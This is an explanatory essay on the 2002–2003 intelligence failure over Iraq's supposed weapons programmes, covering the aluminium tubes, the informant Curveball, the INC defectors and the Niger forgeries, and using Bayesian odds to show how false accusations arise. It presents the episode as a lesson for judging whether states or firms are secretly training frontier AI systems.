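# False accusations of secret weapons programmes: the 2003 Iraq intelligence failure and the detection of hidden AI training

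## What was claimed about Iraq's weapons, and what was true?

In 2002, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, had biological and chemical weapons. Most of the American agencies also wrongly judged that it was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. These claims about weapons of mass destruction (WMD), the collective term for all three types, became the main public case for the US-led invasion of March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and no active programmes. The Robb-Silberman commission (2005), which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the error, called the agencies' work "a major intelligence failure" in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq.

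Some proposals would restrict development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems to a few sanctioned projects, or ban it altogether. Whoever enforced such a rule would have to judge from outside whether a state or firm was secretly training such a system. Well-funded intelligence services made a similar judgement about Iraq's weapons, got it wrong, and a war followed.

### Real weapons, and how Iraq got rid of them

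Suspicion of Iraq had solid grounds. By its own account, Iraq fired over 101,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1988, during its war with Iran, and some 28,500 were left in January 1991, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq’s chemical weapons programme*. It also produced 30,165 litres of biological agent, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and put agent into 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Its engineers worked on several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb, and by 1990 they had built four gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope a weapon needs.

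Foreign intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. In November 1990 the American agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme, so they reasoned that Iraq would probably have no bomb until the late 1990s. They estimated that Iraq had produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, about a thirtieth of the true amount. After an international coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the agencies learned that the nuclear effort had gone well beyond any intelligence service's estimate. The Robb-Silberman commission traces much of the later alarm about Iraq's weapons to that discovery.

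In April 1991 the UN Security Council, in resolution 687, ordered Iraq to give up its WMD and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and tied relief from economic sanctions to compliance. UNSCOM, a special UN commission, checked compliance on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters. Iraq cheated from the start. It declared 48 operational missiles but kept back 85, and declared none of its biological weapons, according to figures from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008).

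The inspections were more intrusive than Saddam had expected, and in the summer of 1991 his government secretly destroyed most of the hidden weapons with no inspector present. It admitted some of this to UNSCOM in March 1992, but the UN had no way to verify the claim. The Arms Control Association recounts that Iraq also denied for four years that it had ever had a biological programme, and admitted it only in 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with evidence of imported bacterial growth media and after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Most of the later confusion arose because by the mid-1990s Iraq had disposed of nearly everything but could not prove it, and had a record of lying about its weapons.

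Saddam stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998 and they left. American and British aircraft then bombed suspected weapons sites. The Security Council set up a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, but Iraq refused to let it in. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, Bush decided at the end of 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, to pursue regime change in Iraq, and the British government tried to steer that policy through the UN. In November 2002 resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspectors returned that month, after four years without inspections, and worked until shortly before the invasion.

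### The estimate of October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction until members of the Senate asked for one in September 2002, during a debate about military action. Their previous thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report. The classified NIE appeared on 1 October. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published a shorter, unclassified paper with almost identical key judgements, as the committee records in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*.

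The agencies had become much more assertive in a short time. In December 2000 they saw no major steps towards a revived nuclear programme. In earlier estimates they wrote that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, but now they wrote that it *has* them. Their estimate of the chemical stockpile rose from 10–100 tonnes to 100–500 tonnes.

The table compares the main judgements with the key findings in the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and its companion chapters. The judgements come from the declassified text reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

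| Subject | The agencies' judgement, October 2002 | The ISG's finding, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies: Iraq is reconstituting its programme and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | Iraq ended the programme in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it; the ability to do so decayed over the years |
| Biological weapons | Iraq has them; most parts of the programme are larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War (high confidence that it has weapons) | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992; no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996 |
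| Mobile laboratories | Iraq has them, and within three to six months they could probably make as much agent as Iraq made in all the years before the Gulf War | No evidence that any existed; two captured trailers almost certainly served to make hydrogen |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has resumed production of mustard and nerve agents and probably holds at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 (high confidence that it has weapons) | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible signs of later production; a small number of old, abandoned munitions |
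| Drones | Iraq is developing an unmanned aircraft probably intended to deliver biological agent; the US Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | Iraq was working on a series of small drones; the Robb-Silberman commission counts the claim about their purpose among the errors |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150-kilometre limit, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | Iraq had fielded new missiles, one of which the UN banned in February 2003; no evidence that it had kept any Scuds |

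The "moderate confidence" in the first row can be read in two ways. In the declassified list of confidence levels, "moderate" applies to the statement that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The claim that Iraq was *continuing* its nuclear programme is listed under "high confidence", in a single line with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The Robb-Silberman commission, however, takes "moderate" to cover the revival of the programme as well as the date. A policymaker who read quickly could have understood it either way.

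US agencies also disagreed openly about the nuclear claim. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but rejected the majority's main evidence, a set of aluminium tubes that turned out to be for rockets. The claim about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

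No agency had located a chemical weapons stockpile, and the NIE conceded that the agencies had "little specific information" about one. Analysts based the lower figure on gaps in Iraq's accounts to the UN, calculating how much agent Iraq could have made from the missing ingredients. For the upper figure, they considered how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War and how much it had the means to deliver. The range was therefore an estimate of what Iraq might have made and hidden.

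The claim that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production came mainly from satellite pictures. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots at about eleven sites. Some were tankers of a type that had accompanied chemical shipments in the 1980s, and the security around them resembled that of special units that analysts believed guarded WMD. Analysts concluded that some of the trucks were possibly carrying chemical munitions. They then inferred from the number of shipments that the quantities were large, and from those quantities that Iraq must be producing again. The ISG later investigated the eleven sites and searched in depth the two with the strongest indicators. It found no chemical munitions, and it found plausible ordinary explanations for the traffic. The chemical and biological rows of the table were also not independent. One CIA analyst told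 the Robb-Silberman commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning that belief in the mobile laboratories had strengthened belief in the chemical stocks.

Missiles were the exception, plausibly because the UN allowed Iraq to build them below the range limit. Iraq therefore had an open industry, declared much of its work, and flew test missiles, which gave the agencies real objects to measure. The agencies still erred about the Scuds, for which the evidence was again a gap in the accounts.

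### How far Iraq was innocent

The ISG judged that Saddam wanted to recreate a WMD capability once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan and relied on what his lieutenants understood him to want. It estimated that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to. It also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, and secret laboratories, run by the Iraqi intelligence service and never declared to the UN, which had tested poisons on people. Iraq was breaching several of its obligations, and an accusation limited to those breaches would have been correct, but the NIE claimed that Iraq already had weapons and was actively producing them.

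The ISG's findings are stronger evidence against a working weapons production effort than against a few leftover weapons. The group comprised over 1,200 British and American experts with unlimited access to sites in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). Charles Duelfer, who led it in its final months, dates its work from May 2003 to September 2004 in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Its members questioned the regime's leaders in custody and checked their answers against captured documents. However, the detainees feared prosecution and had reason to shade their answers, and looters had emptied some sites before the searchers came. Duelfer left open a small possibility that some weapons remained, as the Iraq Inquiry notes. A working production effort with hundreds of tonnes of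 output would have been far harder to miss than leftover weapons, and the ISG's sponsors had a strong incentive to find one.

### The British dossier and the four inquiries

On 24 September 2002, a week before the NIE, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces agreed assessments for British ministers and had never published anything before. Lord Butler, who later reviewed the affair, said in a statement printed in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) that the drafters had lost the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence supported some of its assessments. The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. Butler found the claim unclear and thought the JIC should not have included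 it in that form. The reporting chain behind it later came into doubt.

Most of what the public knows about these errors comes from four official inquiries, and the gaps in their mandates matter as much as their conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported first, in July 2004. It examined how the American agencies had collected and analysed their information and whether anyone had pressured analysts, but left the question of how political leaders had used the resulting intelligence to a later phase.

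Butler's committee, which reported the same month, could examine how British intelligence on Iraq and other countries of concern was collected, assessed and used, but not the reasons for going to war. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought these terms too narrow. Butler replied that the Falklands War inquiry, the government's model for his own, had not considered whether the 1982 war was right either.

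The Robb-Silberman commission was asked to explain why the agencies had been wrong. It had the fullest access to secret American material, including articles from the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence digest the president receives each morning. It reported that no analyst had described changing a judgement under political pressure. But Bush had not authorised it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its lack of findings on that subject is not evidence that they used it properly or improperly.

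Chilcot's inquiry had by far the widest brief, covering British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, Chilcot (2016) said the first question was whether it was "right and necessary" to invade in March 2003. He concluded that ministers and officials had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified" (quoted in Just Security). His inquiry examined the legal advice given to the government but did not rule on whether the war was lawful.

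### Errors and odds

An investigator looking for a banned weapons programme can report one that does not exist (a *false positive*) or miss one that does (a *false negative*). American intelligence agencies made both errors about Iraq, missing most of its nuclear effort in 1990 and judging in 2002 that it had a nuclear programme when it did not. An agency that lowers its threshold of suspicion to catch more violators will also accuse more innocent parties.

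How often a given alarm is false depends on two quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that really are in violation, before anyone has evidence about a particular one. The *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for the question, and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' rule, connects them:

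**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what one should believe after seeing the evidence.

In a hypothetical example, a sports federation tests 2,000 athletes, 20 of whom use a banned drug. The test flags 90 per cent of users and 5 per cent of everyone else, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 5, or 18. The prior odds that an athlete is a user are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. Counting the athletes gives the same answer, since the test catches 18 users and wrongly flags 99 clean athletes. Most of the accused are innocent, even though the test looks rather good, because so few athletes use the drug.

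A second positive would multiply the odds by 18 again, to a little over 3 to 1, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the laboratory reruns the same contaminated sample, the result will be positive whether or not the athlete is clean, so the new ratio is close to 1. Intelligence officers use the term *circular reporting* for a similar mistake, in which one claim reaches analysts by several routes and looks like confirmation. The Robb-Silberman commission saw something similar in the President's Daily Brief, where a steady run of short articles on one topic could look like mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source.

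## How did rocket tubes become evidence of a nuclear programme?

Most American agencies based their judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme mainly on one attempted purchase. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Iraq wanted the tubes for short-range rockets, but the CIA decided they were for centrifuges, and the October 2002 estimate called Iraq's pursuit of them "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. Arms-control officials call goods like these tubes *dual-use*, meaning they have both prohibited and permitted uses.

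### The order and the seizure

*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traced the purchase through interviews with the people who arranged it. Iraq's military procurement body wanted 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. A Baghdad trader passed the order to a firm in Jordan, which found an Australian middleman and a Chinese factory. The factory had made only about 2,000 tubes when the United States objected and the Chinese government asked it to stop. One container had already left Hong Kong, and Jordan seized it. Albright had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in the 1990s and publicly opposed the CIA's case from September 2002. Much of his account comes from unnamed officials, so his descriptions of who behaved badly should be treated with more caution than his measurements.

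The buyers lied about what the tubes were for, which looked incriminating. The owner of the Jordanian firm told his supplier that a Canadian company would turn them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and according to an account in National Review, Iraq's agent described them as race-car parts for Lebanon. But UN sanctions barred Iraq from secretly importing such tubes for any purpose, so a buyer of rocket parts had as much reason to lie as a buyer of centrifuge parts.

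### What a centrifuge needs

The rotor of a gas centrifuge is a thin-walled tube, closed at both ends, that holds uranium hexafluoride gas and spins in a vacuum. The spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Each machine enriches very little, so a plant links thousands of them. The rotor has to be strong, well balanced and wide enough for the gas to circulate.

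The CIA compared the tubes with two old designs, named after the engineers Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe, with aluminium rotors. The table uses Albright's figures, in millimetres, and adds the rocket and a more advanced rotor that Iraq had tested before the 1991 war.

| Object | Length | Outer diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | 900 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminium |
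| Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | 900, cut to 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Italian Medusa rocket, which Iraq copied | 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Zippe-type rotor closest in diameter | under 400 | 76 | 1 | aluminium |
| Iraq's Beams-type rotor, abandoned in 1989 | under 500 | 100 | unknown | aluminium |
| Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor | 614 | about 148 | 1 | carbon fibre |

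Iraq had to trim 32 mm from the tube and cut screw threads to make a rocket body, but to make a Zippe-type rotor it would have had to cut the tube to less than half its length and shave off about 70 per cent of the wall's thickness.

### The two cases

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, argued that the tubes were for centrifuges because of their alloy, price and tolerances (the permitted deviations from their specified dimensions). In November 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) conceded that the tubes might be for rockets, but found the tolerances "extremely high" and the specifications consistent with Iraq's earlier centrifuge rotors. The October 2002 estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority. Some objected that the tubes would make poor centrifuges. CIA analysts replied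 that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminium centrifuges were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help.

The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. The State Department's INR and the IAEA agreed. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note dated 13 September, recorded that Iraq had held 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions when the IAEA inspected its stock in 1996. Inspectors had determined that the factory was making 81 mm rockets. Iraq was also reportedly pressure-testing the new tubes, which suits a rocket motor, whereas a centrifuge rotor would need spin tests. It was buying the tubes no more secretly than ordinary military goods.

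The tubes' alloy and price were weak evidence of a nuclear programme. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had made rockets from the same alloy, 7075-T6, according to *Case Study*. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 per tube, even without the tight tolerances.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tested the tubes for the CIA, found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's carbon-fibre prototype centrifuge had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever operated that many. Albright adds that a plant of 25,000 centrifuges would also need 50,000 bearings, 25,000 casings and 50,000 end caps, and nobody had detected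 Iraq trying to buy them.

The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes. An early test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, until the contractors issued a correction that the CIA took as proof that the tubes could reach 90,000. The Energy Department did not accept the correction. Even a flawless test would only have confirmed that the tubes *could* work as rotors, which every agency already believed.

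### From "could" to "compelling"

The CIA told policymakers that the agencies agreed the tubes could be used for enrichment. The Robb-Silberman commission found that this agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. This was the central mistake, because the likelihood ratio also depends on how well rockets could explain Iraq's order for the tubes.

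Iraq was making rockets whether or not it also had a secret nuclear programme. Let *r* be the chance that the rocket factory would order these tubes, and *c* the chance that a nuclear programme, if there was one, would do so independently. Then an order has probability *r* if there is no nuclear programme and *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* if there is one, which gives:

**likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*] / *r***

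Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 20 per cent. If the rocket factory had an 80 per cent chance of ordering the tubes anyway, the ratio is 84 to 80, or 1.05. An analyst who initially thought a nuclear programme 20 per cent likely would now think it 21 per cent likely. But if the analyst believes the tubes suit rockets so badly that the factory had only a 1 per cent chance of ordering them, the ratio is about 21, and the analyst's estimate rises from 20 to 84 per cent. The tubes are equally suitable for centrifuges in both calculations. The order is stronger evidence in the second only because the analyst believes that rockets are very unlikely to explain it.

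The CIA's main advocate for the centrifuge theory was an analyst known in the press as "Joe", who had worked on the American centrifuge programme. According to Albright, when Joe briefed the IAEA in January 2003, he showed a table that compared the tubes with the Beams and Zippe centrifuges but left out the rocket, although he had its measurements. On a visit in July 2001, he had compared the tubes with a Zippe rotor by weight. Energy Department experts pointed out that he had forgotten the end caps and an internal baffle, so he added the missing weight and offset it by thinning the wall from 3.3 mm to 1 mm. Critics concluded that he was designing a centrifuge to fit the tubes.

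### The Army analysts' mistake

The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, supported the claim that the tubes did not suit rockets. In September 2002 they judged the alloy and tolerances "highly unlikely" to be meant for rocket motor cases. They also thought the walls were too thick.

The tubes' walls were exactly as thick as those of the rocket Iraq already made. NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the Robb-Silberman commission they had not known that rocket's dimensions. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received its report and had no access to the IAEA's information. They also did not know the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian original or comparable American rockets. NGIC later admitted to the Senate committee that lightweight rockets typically use 7075-T6 aluminium.

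CIA analysts became more confident because the government's rocket experts at NGIC seemed to agree with them, and the CIA's own assessment cited NGIC as the "national experts". One CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa rocket's exact specifications, which could have shown that NGIC was wrong. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea, saying it did not need the specifications because the tubes were for centrifuges.

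### The rocket explanation as a cover story

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. NGIC called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the agencies' disagreement. Analysts applied similar reasoning to much of the other evidence that contradicted their view.

Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets proved little by itself, since Iraq would probably have said so whether or not it was true. The older records were much better evidence, because Iraq could not have made them up in response to the 2001 seizure. They showed that it had told inspectors about the rocket and its alloy in 1996 and had bought 160,000 tubes of the same dimensions in the 1980s. Iraq could still have been hiding a centrifuge purchase inside a real rocket programme, but it would have placed the same order if the tubes were only for rockets,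 so the order was not evidence of a hidden purchase.

The IAEA investigated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. By February 2003 it had confirmed that Iraq was making the rockets, but it was still investigating whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges and had asked Iraq to explain their tolerances. On 7 March it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets.

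### Why the tolerances were so tight

The tolerances were the hardest part of the order to explain, since even the Energy Department thought them excessive for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group traced them to a committee that Iraq set up in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. The committee narrowed the allowed range of outer diameters from 0.4 mm in earlier drawings to 0.1 mm. It also let the weight of each rocket body vary by only 30 grams either way, compared with 150 in a 1997 drawing. Iraq demanded careful packing and a protective coating because tubes from the 1980s had corroded in outdoor storage.

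Much of this precision had no good engineering reason. One member said the committee wanted to return to the Italian design, but the Italian rocket's diameter tolerance was four times looser. Other accounts describe officials who tightened specifications to look effective to Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the feared head of military industry. The lead production engineer also worried that he would have to pay for rejected tubes, and Iraqi managers could go to prison for such debts. To make sure the tubes would pass inspection after machining, he made the requirement for even wall thickness twice as tight as the rocket reportedly needed. His fear is plausible given Albright's account of the Baghdad trader, who fled the country when he could not fill the order.

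The ISG admitted that some evidence did not fit this account. In late 2002 Iraq began making its own tubes to looser tolerances, and the production engineer said they would work just as well. The Iraqi army approved the looser design in January 2003. Yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for tubes made to the stricter specification when the war began. The ISG blamed this largely on bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials, and thought the approval had probably come too late to change the foreign order. A foreign intelligence service also reported that someone had asked a supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the rocket launcher, but the ISG could not establish a clear connection to Iraq.

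These unexplained details suggest that the rockets never needed such precise tubes, but they offer little support for the centrifuge theory. Iraq would have had to machine the tubes heavily to make rotors, which would have removed the precise surfaces it was paying for. The Energy Department had also given the Senate committee a simpler explanation, that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly tight tolerances when they copy someone else's equipment.

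### How the Energy Department still reached the wrong answer

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed with the majority about the nuclear programme. Its September 2002 note argued that other indicators "collectively" showed that Iraq intended to revive it. These included attempts to buy magnets, machine tools and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear scientists, building work at suspect sites, and a report, later traced to forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

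Each indicator was weak. There was no evidence that Iraq had obtained the equipment, and the sources who reported the magnet purchases thought the magnets were probably for missiles. The October estimate said many workers at the planned magnet factory had come from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on a different enrichment method. The Robb-Silberman commission called the department's reasoning "a flawed analytical position".

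Weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent and each is more likely with a nuclear programme than without one. Five such pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together multiply the odds of a programme by about 2.5, enough to raise its probability from 20 per cent to 38 per cent. If each is just as likely without a programme, all five together add nothing. A country with a large missile industry buys magnets and machine tools and employs engineers whether or not it has a nuclear programme.

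The same calculation has to include missing evidence, which a list of suspicious purchases leaves out. If a real centrifuge programme had a 50 per cent chance of revealing itself through purchases of bearings or end caps, finding no such purchases would halve the odds and lower the probability from 38 per cent to 24.

INR was the only agency to dissent on the nuclear programme as a whole, judging that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". The Energy Department's analyst at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure, but told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The department's vote made the majority's case look stronger than it was. The CIA and DIA relied mainly on tubes that the department thought were for rockets, while the department relied partly on a uranium report that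 the other agencies gave little weight.

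## How did false informants and forged documents get past the agencies?

The October 2002 estimate contained several fabrications, including the uranium report that the Energy Department relied on and Curveball's story about mobile laboratories. One source who seemed to confirm Curveball's story was a known *fabricator*, the intelligence term for a source who makes up his information. In each case, someone in an American agency had raised doubts before the estimate appeared.

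### Curveball's story

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who had studied chemical engineering, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. At first he reportedly said he had embezzled government money and would face prison at home. Later he told German officials that he had graduated top of his class and helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him until September 2001, and Germany granted him asylum.

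The BND would not let American officers question him, claiming that he refused to speak to Americans. It passed his information to the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA branch that handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that service circulated almost 100 reports from him, according to *Case Study*. He described several mobile production units and a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. His descriptions were detailed, and American contractors found that the units' design would work.

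The agencies grew more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" but said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced any agent. In October 2001 WINPAC, the CIA centre that analysed foreign weapons programmes, judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. By late September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

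Nobody had properly checked who Curveball was. Defense HUMINT officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought a source was valid if analysts found his information credible. The analysts did find Curveball's information credible, but they could judge only whether it was consistent and technically plausible. Officers who run sources would have had to find out whether he had worked where he claimed and what he hoped to gain.

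### The warnings

In May 2000 a Defense Department officer attached to the CIA met Curveball for a medical check to see whether he had been near biological agents. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

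The bluntest warning about Curveball came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002, when the CIA division chief responsible for relations with the BND asked a BND official for access to him. According to the chief, the official replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this publicly. The chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the CIA had other sources on the laboratories.

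On 19 December one of his subordinates argued the matter with WINPAC's biological weapons analyst. She said that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that his information had improved while he needed help with resettlement and declined once he had residence papers. The analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. An assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had called the meeting, and the assistant deferred to the analyst as the "master of [the Curveball] case".

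The assistant's draft summary listed satellite pictures of buildings that Curveball had described, Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation", and the favourable opinions of several allied services. Any Iraqi who knew the area could have described the buildings. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that such pictures counted as corroboration even though nobody could find the laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. The documents were relevant because Iraq had once considered mobile production, but they did not show that it had built anything. The allied services were judging the same man's story.

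On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, nevertheless used it at the UN nine days later. The division chief told the Robb-Silberman commission that he had warned McLaughlin in person and Tenet by telephone, but neither man remembered a warning. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when it was written down and as it moved up the CIA.

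### How the story collapsed

After the invasion, WINPAC analysts interviewed Curveball's former supervisors in Iraq, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. Travel records showed that he was abroad during the supposed 1998 accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and recalled his reports that May, after resistance from some of its managers. In late 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, one analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and eventually forced out.

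Janabi admitted in February 2011 that he had made up the story, and told The Guardian that he had done it to topple Saddam. The CIA had guessed that he wanted permanent asylum. His reporting declined after he received residence papers, which fits the CIA's explanation better. He may have had both motives, but a man whose lies had helped to justify a war had reason to claim a political one.

### The sources who seemed to confirm him

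The October estimate attributed its judgement on mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, but they contributed very unequally.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| Another Iraqi asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003; the DIA had still not recalled it by 2005 |
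| A defector from the Iraqi National Congress | 1, in early 2002 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but did not recall the report |
| A source whose details remain classified | 1 | The Robb-Silberman commission also found him "problematic" |

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi, had spent years urging Saddam's overthrow. In February 2002 its Washington representatives introduced a defector named Harith to the DIA, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA and a foreign service soon concluded that he was lying, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes Senate committee findings that the notice also said the INC had coached him. Five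 CIA assessments and the October estimate still cited his claim as corroboration.

Defense HUMINT had warned its readers about Harith but had not recalled his report. The computer system did not attach the warning to the report, and the text did not always make clear who the source was, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise his information. They began using his information again in July 2002. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that some of the material came from Harith.

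Another INC defector described a possible new nuclear site, and the estimate included his claim. American intelligence officials later believed that he had never visited the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*.

How much the INC influenced the estimate is disputed. The CIA's review, cited by the Robb-Silberman commission, called the effect of the INC's two defectors "negligible". *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006), from a separate Senate committee investigation, concluded that INC sources had directly influenced the judgements on mobile laboratories and the nuclear programme, according to *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, rejected that conclusion as misleading. The agencies would probably have made the same claim about mobile laboratories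 without Harith, since they had Curveball. But Harith made Curveball's story look independently confirmed, an effect that counting reports would miss.

*The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) points out that both the Senate committee and the Robb-Silberman commission rejected the claim that the INC had coached Curveball too. Many people assumed it had, because a close relative of his had ties to the group.

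### The Niger letters

The uranium story began with a real trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, Wissam al-Zahawie, in February 1999. Uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. In late 2001 and early 2002, Italian intelligence sent the CIA three reports of a uranium deal. One gave the supposed "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons. The CIA found the information consistent with what it already knew about the ambassador's visit, but a forger who knew about the visit would have made the story fit it.

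The agreement was a forgery, and the forger's identity is uncertain. According to The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*, Western intelligence attributed the sale to an "underpaid African diplomat" who had received a few thousand dollars from the Italians.

Vice President Dick Cheney asked the CIA for more information, and in February 2002 it sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known if one existed. But he also recalled an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean uranium. The CIA treated this as some support for the claim that Iraq was looking for uranium. The State Department's INR disagreed, and in the October estimate it called the African claims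 "highly dubious", as Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* records.

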